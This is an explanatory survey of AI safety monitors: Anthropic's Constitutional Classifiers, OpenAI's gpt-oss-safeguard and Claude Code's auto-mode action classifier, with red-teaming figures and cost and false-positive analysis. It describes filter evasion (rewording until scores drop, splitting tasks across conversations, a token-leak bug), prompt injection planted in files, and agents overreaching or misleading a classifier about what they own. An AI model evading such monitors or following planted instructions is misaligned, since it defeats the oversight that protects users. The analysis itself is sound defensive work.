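A written policy can also guide a monitor without anyone translating it into formal rules. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a policy text called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the method to stop people from using Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

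Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people can sometimes get around that training with prompts called jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a field. A person without scientific training would need detailed, reliable answers at many stages of making a weapon, so a jailbreak that worked on only one question would not help much.

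### From a constitution to a filter

The constitution that Sharma and colleagues published covers chemical weapons. Its harmful categories include acquiring, producing and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A much longer list of harmless categories includes the chemistry of cooking, batteries and soap. The constitution is closer to a rule list than to a broad principle, although a model has to interpret each category when it writes the filter's training examples.

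Anthropic gives the categories to a model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. The model writes questions in each category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Anthropic makes more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and adds harmless text from contractors.

The 2025 system used two classifiers trained on this material. One read the user's input. The other read Claude's reply as it appeared and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. In a test on 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, it stopped the reply only after harmful information had appeared in 1.17% of cases.

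### Why the list includes harmless categories

A classifier trained only on weapons chemistry and everyday conversation could learn to tell them apart by detecting any chemistry at all. It would then give a high score to a question about car batteries. The operator could avoid that false alarm by raising the threshold, but the classifier would also miss more requests about weapons.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from the harmless categories, using the same general pool of harmless text for both. Adding the harmless categories improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, because the classifier could better separate attacks from the harmless questions that the researchers used to set its threshold.

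The harmless list includes Ponzi schemes, ransomware and hacking into hospitals alongside baking and making a sandwich. These crimes count as harmless only because this filter is supposed to ignore everything except chemical weapons. Leaving out the harmless chemistry, the unrelated crimes or the everyday topics made the classifiers worse.

Anthropic later used the harmless categories to correct a filter already in use. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts to comment, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

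### The 2025 tests

Sharma and colleagues first paid people to attack a prototype, a practice called red-teaming. They invited 405 people, of whom 183 actively participated over two months, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make Claude answer ten forbidden questions in detail. Based on usage logs, the participants spent an estimated 4,700 hours on the task, or 3,000 by a cautious estimate. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gave.

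However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate was too high for deployment, and any filter that blocks so much traffic should be hard to get past.

The researchers then built a more practical version with a longer harmless list, more training data and new thresholds, using a smaller language model as the classifier. They tested it on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few for the difference to be statistically significant.

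The classifiers raised computing costs by an estimated 23.7%. In the sample behind this estimate, the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so most of the extra cost came from having a second model read the input.

The drop from 44% to 0.38% reflects both better training and a narrower constitution. The prototype's constitution covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the later one covered only chemical weapons. With the improved training but the broader constitution, the false positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%.

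False alarms were also unevenly distributed, which an average over all traffic doesn't show. The chemical-weapons classifiers blocked 3.4% of chemistry questions from a collection of real chats, on top of those Claude itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such errors at the same level of robustness. This suggests that the smaller ones made errors because they weren't good enough at advanced chemistry, rather than because the constitution set the wrong limits.

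Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the paper, describes a public test of a chemical-weapons filter that February. Participants had a week to get detailed answers to eight questions. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have had to test it in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated repeat offenders and retrained the filter.

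### Constitutional Classifiers++

The first system judged inputs and replies separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past it by making the input and the reply each look harmless on its own. They built an exchange classifier, which reads a reply together with the conversation that led to it. In red-teaming, it had about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as their version of the older design, but it took 50% more compute to run.

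To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap check in front of the expensive one. In the final system, the cheap check is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing text. Claude has to compute these numbers anyway to write its reply. At each token the probe only calculates a weighted sum,

z = w · a + b

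where a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. A standard function then converts the score z, known as a logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate language model.

The training labels create a difficulty, because each one describes a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learned the label at every token would come to suspect those sentences too. The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give position t in the exchange a training weight of

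exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ)

where z̄ₜ is the average score at that position and the sum runs over all positions. Positions with high scores dominate, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has little influence. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange receives a large weight, and training corrects it. Averaging also prevents one odd token from triggering the filter.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a language model trained on examples from the constitution. The final score combines both:

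z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose a farmer's question about pesticides gets a score of 1 from the probe, which corresponds to a 73% probability of harm, and −6 from the classifier. The combined score is −2.15, or a probability of about 10%, so the second check has largely reversed the result of the first.

Combining the probe with a classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier, which is a good reason not to let it block anything alone. It reads activations, but its training labels derive from the constitution, so it isn't an anomaly detector.

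### One million exchanges through two stages

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the filter's results were recorded but didn't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

Out of a million exchanges, the probe would clear 945,000 and send 55,000 to the classifier. The classifier would clear 54,500 of those and flag the remaining 500. If the probe blocked all 55,000 itself, the system would refuse 110 times as many exchanges.

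The classifier processes only about one exchange in 18, which accounts for most of the savings in computing. A newer classifier had already reduced the computing needed about threefold. With the probe added, the final system needs about 40 times less computing than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the lighter 2025 design. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it uses roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

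Two-stage screening misses any harmful exchange that the probe clears, because only escalated exchanges reach the classifier. The system's recall is the probe's recall multiplied by the share of escalated harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. If the probe escalated 95 of 100 harmful exchanges and the classifier flagged 90% of those, the system would catch about 86. The operator therefore sets the probe's threshold low and accepts many unnecessary escalations.

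The paper compares four designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming attempts | Live queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

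Anthropic presents the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But the researchers' own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The final system's main advantage is its lower cost.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system. A weakness counted as serious if one attack obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The red-teamers found one such attack and no universal jailbreak.

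These counts are small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 serious weaknesses on average, and if the attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The result favors the new system but is far from conclusive, especially because Anthropic had changed some of the questions and the rewards in the meantime.

### Is a refusal rate a false positive rate?

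Anthropic's blog post describes 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused, which includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Nobody has published how many of the flagged queries were harmful, so the 500 flags in a million could mean very different things:

| Harmful exchanges among the 500 flagged | False positive rate | Precision |
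|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | about 0.050% | 1% |
| 250 | about 0.025% | 50% |
| 450 | about 0.005% | 90% |

As long as harm is rare, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, so ordinary users will seldom meet a wrongful refusal. But an investigator can't tell from this rate whether a given flag is likely to be real.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted in live traffic between December 2025 and August 2026. WDBO reported that in one case Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application that involved gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more harmful. Even an expert might not know how to label such a request. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* points out that a legitimate scientist and someone developing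 a weapon could ask many of the same questions.

Reading flagged cases can help show how many involve real misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters had not run for eleven months on platforms where contractors test and rate its models. After discovering this, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both good and bad uses. The flags came from a different kind of monitor and an unusual group of users, so they can't be used to estimate the precision of Constitutional Classifiers++.

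A false positive rate also depends on whose definition of harm is used. Fable 5's filter still deliberately blocks requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. A vaccine researcher whose request is blocked would consider it a false positive, even though the flag is correct under the constitution.

### Variations within a category and harms outside it

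The classifiers cover variations within a listed category much better than AgentSpec's rules or network signatures do. A single category can yield thousands of training examples in many languages and styles, and the classifier generalizes from them, to some extent, to forms it has never seen. The 2025 system blocked over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, which used disguises absent from its training examples.

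The chemical-weapons classifier learned from examples to let through harms outside its listed categories, such as ransomware and assassination plots, whereas a signature only fails to match an attack that nobody described. Anthropic relies on Claude's own training and other safeguards to handle these other harms. This division is reasonable for known dangers, but it leaves no specialized filter for dangers that nobody has thought of.

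Categories can be broader, and researchers have generated data the same way to train monitors for scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues its own goals. But a broad category can block too much, as when Fable 5's first biology filter blocked almost the entire subject.

Tom's Guide notes that someone can divide a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. An exchange classifier checks one conversation at a time, so it can miss a plan spread over several conversations or accounts even if the constitution covers the whole plan.

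### Getting past the filter

Attackers can't argue with these classifiers as they could with a judge that weighs excuses, but they can keep trying different wordings until one gets a low score. Outside the bounty program, expert red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for the version of the two-stage design that had no probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising a request also tends to make the answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions, and its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two worried them because it suggested that an attacker might find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

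Probes may make evasion harder, because an attacker has to influence the model's internal activations as well as the visible text. Anthropic argues that this is much more difficult. Red-teaming found one serious weakness in the final system and five in the version without a probe. These results are consistent with Anthropic's view, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

When developers respond to a particular attack, false alarms can rise again. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier for Fable 5 blocked one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

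An attacker can sometimes get past the filter without fooling the classifier. During the 2025 red-teaming, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply, which made one report briefly look like a universal jailbreak. The eleven-month gap on the contractor platforms was more serious. According to The Next Web, a setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic had no record of what the filters would have caught.

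### A readable text and an unexplained score

Anyone with access to a constitution can read what the filter is supposed to block, and experts in biology can criticize it without knowing machine learning. But the classifier returns only a score. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* tells developers that a blocked request contained content that "matched patterns" associated with certain weapons. It doesn't identify the category or the words that raised the score. By contrast, a security analyst who receives a Suricata alert can look up the rule that triggered it.

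The constitution may not predict a classifier's score. It permits ordinary advanced chemistry, yet the 2025 classifiers flagged about a quarter of the hardest chemistry questions. The underlying model's earlier training can also affect what the classifier flags. Sharma and colleagues got better results by starting from a model without safety training than from one that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless. They suspected that the safety-trained model had learned to treat all talk of explosives as harmful, while the constitution permits some of it.

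Changing the constitution has no effect until the developer generates new data and retrains the classifier, unlike in systems where a model reads the policy each time it makes a judgment. Anthropic's revision of the biology constitution removed many false alarms at once, but the company still had to test whether the new classifier caught what the old one had.

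## gpt-oss-safeguard: a written policy read at each judgment

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, two models that can apply a changed policy without retraining. The operator gives the model a written policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, an AI model's reply or a whole conversation (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label and its reasoning.

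Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. They are fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models and follow the design of Safety Reasoner, a tool OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to label content under OpenAI's policies, rewarding it when its judgments matched those of human experts.

### Changing a verdict by editing the policy

OpenAI suggests that a video game forum could use gpt-oss-safeguard to find posts about cheating. If the forum's policy is "Flag posts that explain how to cheat", and someone posts a trick for getting unlimited gold in a single-player game, the model should flag the post. The moderators might then decide that cheating in a single-player game harms nobody, and add "Posts about single-player games are allowed" to the policy. The model should let the same post through on the next run.

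A conventional classifier learns only from examples labeled under the policy, not from the policy's text. To make the same change, the forum would have to relabel its examples of single-player cheating and retrain the classifier.

*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) paired records of AI agents' behavior with policies of 1 to 100 rules. A model trained on fixed categories of harm judged 59% of the cases correctly and found only 27% of the violations. After further training to apply whatever policy it received, the same model judged 89% correctly. Small differences in a policy's wording can decide a case. An agent that tries and fails to delete a file has broken a rule against attempting deletions but not a rule against completing them.

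The policy's content also matters. *PolicyGuard* (2026), a system that checks what people send to coding assistants, classified 96.8% of 927 prompts correctly with its full written policy. The same underlying model classified 64.6% correctly with a one-line instruction and 61.4% with irrelevant text as long as the policy.

An operator can give gpt-oss-safeguard a list of prohibitions, a broad principle or a mix of both, so its coverage of unforeseen harm depends mostly on what the operator writes. When a new kind of harm appears, the operator can add it to the policy at once, but somebody has to notice it first. Writing the policy is also difficult. When OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers in March 2026, it warned that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and that the resulting policies can leave gaps or filter too much.

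### OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports three tests. In an internal test, the models received several policies at once, and OpenAI counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. The other two used public datasets: a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022, and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to an open-source chatbot. For these OpenAI reported the F1 score, which combines precision p and recall r:

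F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

| Model | All labels correct, internal test | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A score of 46.3% looks poor, but the scoring rule is strict. Suppose there are five policies and a model is right 86% of the time on each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all five labels are right is

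0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47

which is close to the larger model's score. OpenAI did not publish the number of policies. With two policies, the same score would require only 68% accuracy on each, and with ten it would require about 93%. Errors may also cluster on the same difficult inputs, in which case the accuracy on each policy would be lower than these figures.

The rule also magnifies differences between models. In the five-policy example, a model with 80% accuracy on each policy would get all five right 33% of the time, which is about gpt-oss-120b's score. A six-point difference in accuracy on each policy would then account for the whole 14-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and its safeguard version. This may partly explain why the models differ much less on the public datasets. On the 2022 set, the difference between Safety Reasoner and the safeguard models isn't statistically significant.

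OpenAI used its own policies, or prompts adapted from them, on the public datasets, so the results give little evidence of how well the models follow a policy written by someone else. The results also don't include a false positive rate on ordinary traffic.

### Accuracy and cost

OpenAI states two limits of gpt-oss-safeguard. First, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform it, so training one may be the better choice for complex risks.

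Such a classifier may not need human labels. Mazza and Levi (2026), in *BARRED*, had language models write difficult examples for a single policy and debate whether each label was right. They then fine-tuned small models on the examples that survived. One of the four policies told a customer service agent how to respond when a user repeated a message three times. Another concerned health advice. Accuracy on the test cases that people had written or selected was as follows:

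| Task | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated messages | 89% | 92% | 96% |
| Employees' locations | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| Research plans | 87% | 87% | 93% |
| Health advice | 75% | 79% | 89% |

The test sets had only 112 to 200 cases each, and the authors work for Plurai, the company that developed the method. Still, the results weaken one of the main arguments for reading a policy at each judgment, that many developers lack enough examples to train a classifier. Reading the policy still has an advantage when policies change often, because each change would otherwise require generating new examples and training again.

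The second limit is that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much time and compute to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI handles this problem with Safety Reasoner much as Anthropic does with its two-stage classifiers. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall find the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In some cases, the user sees the reply while Safety Reasoner runs in the background, and OpenAI intervenes if Safety Reasoner finds a problem. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and relaxes them as it learns about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute.

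The extra computing doesn't always improve accuracy. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares GuardReasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it labels content, with a small classifier trained on the same examples. The two performed about equally well on standard moderation tests, although the classifier used roughly a hundredth of the computing. When Na set each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless cases, the classifier caught 45% of the harmful ones and GuardReasoner only 10%. GuardReasoner's scores clustered near 0 and 1, so they ranked borderline cases poorly. These tests used fixed categories of harm, which removes the main advantage of a model that can read a policy. But operators of gpt-oss-safeguard may have a similar problem. It returns a label rather than a calibrated probability, so they can't reduce false alarms just by raising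 a threshold and may have to rewrite the policy instead.

### Unfamiliar and altered policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard on policies it had not seen before. Each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot came with three policies written for it. The first had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third had a similar structure but used the terms of an invented framework, so that a model couldn't rely on what it already knew about safety policies. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation violated.

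| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| Invented framework | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

This scoring is as strict as OpenAI's. If errors were independent, 38.6% on 16 rules would correspond to about 94% accuracy on each rule. At that accuracy, a model would get all 29 rules of the longer policy right about 18% of the time. The actual figure was 2%, so the policy's length can't explain most of the drop. The model had trouble working out how the rules affected one another.

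Asking about one rule at a time, with its exceptions and conditions already attached, raised the score on the second kind of policy from 2.0% to 42.3%. It helped much less with the invented frameworks. An operator with a complicated policy should probably also ask about one rule at a time, though someone has to organize the policy first and the model has to run once per rule.

Some of GPT-5.5's errors came from matching words instead of meaning. It sometimes treated a chatbot that mentioned or rejected a prohibited claim as endorsing it. It also applied exceptions because of one suggestive phrase, even though the rest of the conversation showed that they didn't apply. Zhang and colleagues used language models to write the conversations and policies and to vote on the correct answers. Experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they reviewed, but nobody measured how trained human moderators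 would do on the same task.

Removing a rule is another way to test whether a model follows its policy. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took conversations that violated a policy and deleted only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which was trained to apply supplied policies, did so in only 36%. Reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 82% to 74%. The experiment didn't include gpt-oss-safeguard, but it shows that a model can accept a policy as input and still judge partly by what it learned in training. If that training leads the model to flag something the operator has deliberately permitted, the flag is a false alarm.

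Training on supplied policies may also transfer poorly from one set of policies to another. Feng and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model outscored DynaGuard-8B by 89% to 64% on the test Feng and colleagues built, but trailed it by 72% to 80% on the test DynaGuard's developers built. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) also tested image filters under 28 policy variants and found that existing ones were brittle when the policy changed.

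### Content that gives instructions

A model that interprets content may also follow instructions inside it. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard say a phrase that its system message, the operator's instructions, had forbidden. The larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, compared with 78% and 64% for the gpt-oss models they were fine-tuned from. OpenAI doesn't know why the fine-tuned versions did worse. It ran the tests in a chat setting, but the models are intended for classification, so the failure rates may not hold there. Still, people who write posts have an interest in how those posts are labeled, so an operator should test whether a post can influence its own label.

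### Are the stated reasons reliable?

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model's download page, advertises "Reasoned decisions, not just scores" and says that access to the reasoning makes debugging easier and increases trust. The reasoning gives a moderator much more information than a Constitutional Classifier's score. If the model wrongly flags the post about unlimited gold, the moderator can see whether it overlooked the exception for single-player games or misunderstood the post.

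However, OpenAI's technical report warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy. For instance, the model might write that the forum bans all discussion of cheating when the policy bans only instructions for it. OpenAI chose not to train the reasoning directly so that it would remain useful for monitoring how the model reaches its decisions. A moderator can catch a misquoted rule by comparing the reasoning with the policy, but someone has to take the time to do this for each flag.

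The label may also contradict the reasoning. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found in *ConsisGuard* that some models identified a harm in their reasoning and then answered "safe", while others answered "unsafe" after reasoning that supported allowing the content. They recommend checking that the reasoning applies the policy correctly and that the label follows from the reasoning.

Reasoning can pass both checks without having caused the verdict. When Na had GuardReasoner write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. Na also trained a probe on the model's activations at the verdict, and found that it gave about the same probability of harm near the start of the reasoning as at the verdict. Na concludes that the model had mostly decided before it began to reason. The first result is weak evidence for this, since sound reasoning should also reach the same answer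 twice. The probe result is better evidence, but GuardReasoner uses fixed categories. *SingGuard* (2026) describes a model that gives a quick verdict before its reasoning, and also raises the concern that the reasoning may simply rationalize that verdict.

Reasoning seems to matter more when the policy is unfamiliar. It made Qwen3-4B more responsive to a deleted rule, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, more reasoning helped GPT-5.5 most with the invented frameworks and hardly at all with separate rules. Na also expects it to help with rules that depend on one another. But a model can benefit from reasoning without accurately explaining its decision. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) notes that developers of such models often present the reasoning as an explanation but generally don't test whether it is faithful.

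Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can test whether a verdict depended on the rule cited in the model's output. The operator can delete that rule and submit the post again. If the label stays the same and no other rule covers the post, the verdict did not depend on the cited rule.

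## Claude Code's auto mode: rules and judgment of user intent combined

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the prompts that ask users to approve an agent's commands one by one. Before the agent takes a risky action, a language model checks the action against a written policy, much as gpt-oss-safeguard does with content. The policy lists dangerous actions, but users can authorize most of them, so the model has to decide whether an action is on the list and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available that July.

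### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to "clean up the PR". A PR, or pull request, is a set of changes offered for others to review, and this one comes from a branch called login-fix. The agent combines several untidy changes into one and then tries to force-push the branch, which would overwrite the version on the shared server.

Claude Code first compares the command with the permission rules in the user's settings, which are text patterns and simpler than AgentSpec's rules. A deny rule blocks a matching command, an ask rule prompts the user for approval, and an allow rule normally lets the command run with no further check. If the programmer had previously allowed every command that begins with `git push`, the force-push would run at this point.

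If no rule matches, Claude Code checks the type of action. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, because users can review and undo those edits with version control. A force-push is neither a read nor an edit to a project file, so Claude Code sends it to the classifier, a separate language model.

The classifier screens actions in two stages, like the newer Constitutional Classifiers. In the first stage it answers only yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise the classifier decides again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully first. Only this final instruction in the prompt changes, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

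Anthropic gives the classifier an order of precedence for its decision:

| Type of rule | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Sending secrets to an outside server | Always blocks |
| Soft deny | Force-pushing | Blocks unless an exception or the user's request permits it |
| Allow exception | Installing packages the project already lists | Overrides a soft deny |
| Explicit user intent | "Force-push login-fix" | Overrides a soft deny for that action |

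The force-push goes to the project's own server, so no hard deny applies. But it matches a soft deny, and no exception covers it. The programmer asked for a clean-up without mentioning a force-push, so the classifier should block the command. The agent then learns which rule the command matched and can try something else, such as pushing the cleaned-up version to a new branch.

If the programmer replies "force-push login-fix", the classifier should allow the push. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a reply of "you can force-push" would not be enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user makes clear that it applies to later ones.

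Users can restrict the agent in the same way. If the programmer says "don't push", the classifier should block even pushes that the default rules allow, until the programmer lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, because Claude Code doesn't save it as a rule. The restriction can therefore be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

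The classifier's rules are written in ordinary language. In March it had more than twenty default block rules, covering destruction and data theft, weakened security, use of untrusted code or services, and actions that bypass review or affect other people. By late November the documentation listed about 45 kinds of blocked action. Some, such as running a command with a flag that turns off a safety check, are as narrow as a network signature. Others are close to a principle. One covers deleting any database or similar resource that the agent didn't create in the session and the user didn't name.

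In auto mode, user intent mostly removes flags. An action usually has to match a block rule before the classifier checks whether the user agreed to it. How well auto mode covers misbehavior nobody foresaw therefore depends largely on how broadly Anthropic has written the block rules.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves the explanations out because an agent could claim, for instance, that a cluster job it wants to delete is "definitely agent-owned".

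Claude Code also removes the results of tool calls from the classifier's input, since web pages and files may contain instructions planted by an attacker. For example, a file might contain an instruction to send a project's passwords to a website for "validation". The classifier never reads the file, but it can see the agent trying to send passwords to a site the user never mentioned, which is enough to block the action. A separate program scans tool results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

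When Anthropic also gave the classifier the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a longer record is harder to read and gives the agent's account more influence. When the classifier saw only tool calls, without the user's messages, it had the fewest misses of any version but also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design leaves the classifier without some facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it. Anthropic has since given the classifier a few more facts. It now reads the project's CLAUDE.md file, which contains standing instructions for the agent. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and checks whether a push is going to a public or private repository.

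When the main agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the main agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the main agent asked for looks authorized. Claude Code therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare them with what the user wrote.

Auto mode treats the user's words as consent, so they strongly influence which actions it allows. *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defenses, tested auto mode by getting an agent to propose particular tool calls. When the user's message contained the instruction to make the call, auto mode allowed it every time. This is mostly what Anthropic intended, but it means that auto mode offers little protection against a harmful request from the user.

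### How users' own rules decay

Before auto mode, a user who was tired of prompts could write allow rules. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had added at least one rule allowing shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule that was almost as broad, such as one allowing any command that starts Python, because an agent can write a Python program to do nearly anything.

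Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule had one that was too broad. If they are shares of the rule writers, about half of them had one that was too broad, which is roughly 24% of all users. The share of users with allow rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

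A broad rule saves the user several interruptions an hour, while the harm it permits may never occur. Users could also avoid prompts more simply by turning off permission checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules and restores them when the user leaves it. Commands that match a narrow rule still skip the classifier, which can let through a destructive option that the rule's author didn't anticipate, as with the rule for `git push`. A setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the user's allow rules, but each command then must wait for a decision.

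Better discipline wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because text patterns can't express many of the limits that people want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in people's CLAUDE.md files and estimated that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce only 16.6% of them. The study's human labels suggest that the true share is even lower. "Never commit secrets", for instance, depends on what a file contains, which a permission pattern doesn't inspect. A model that reads CLAUDE.md can at least try to apply such a rule.

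Letting people set rules in plainer language may not help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The group that set rules blocked the least overreach, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than the group that relied on the model.

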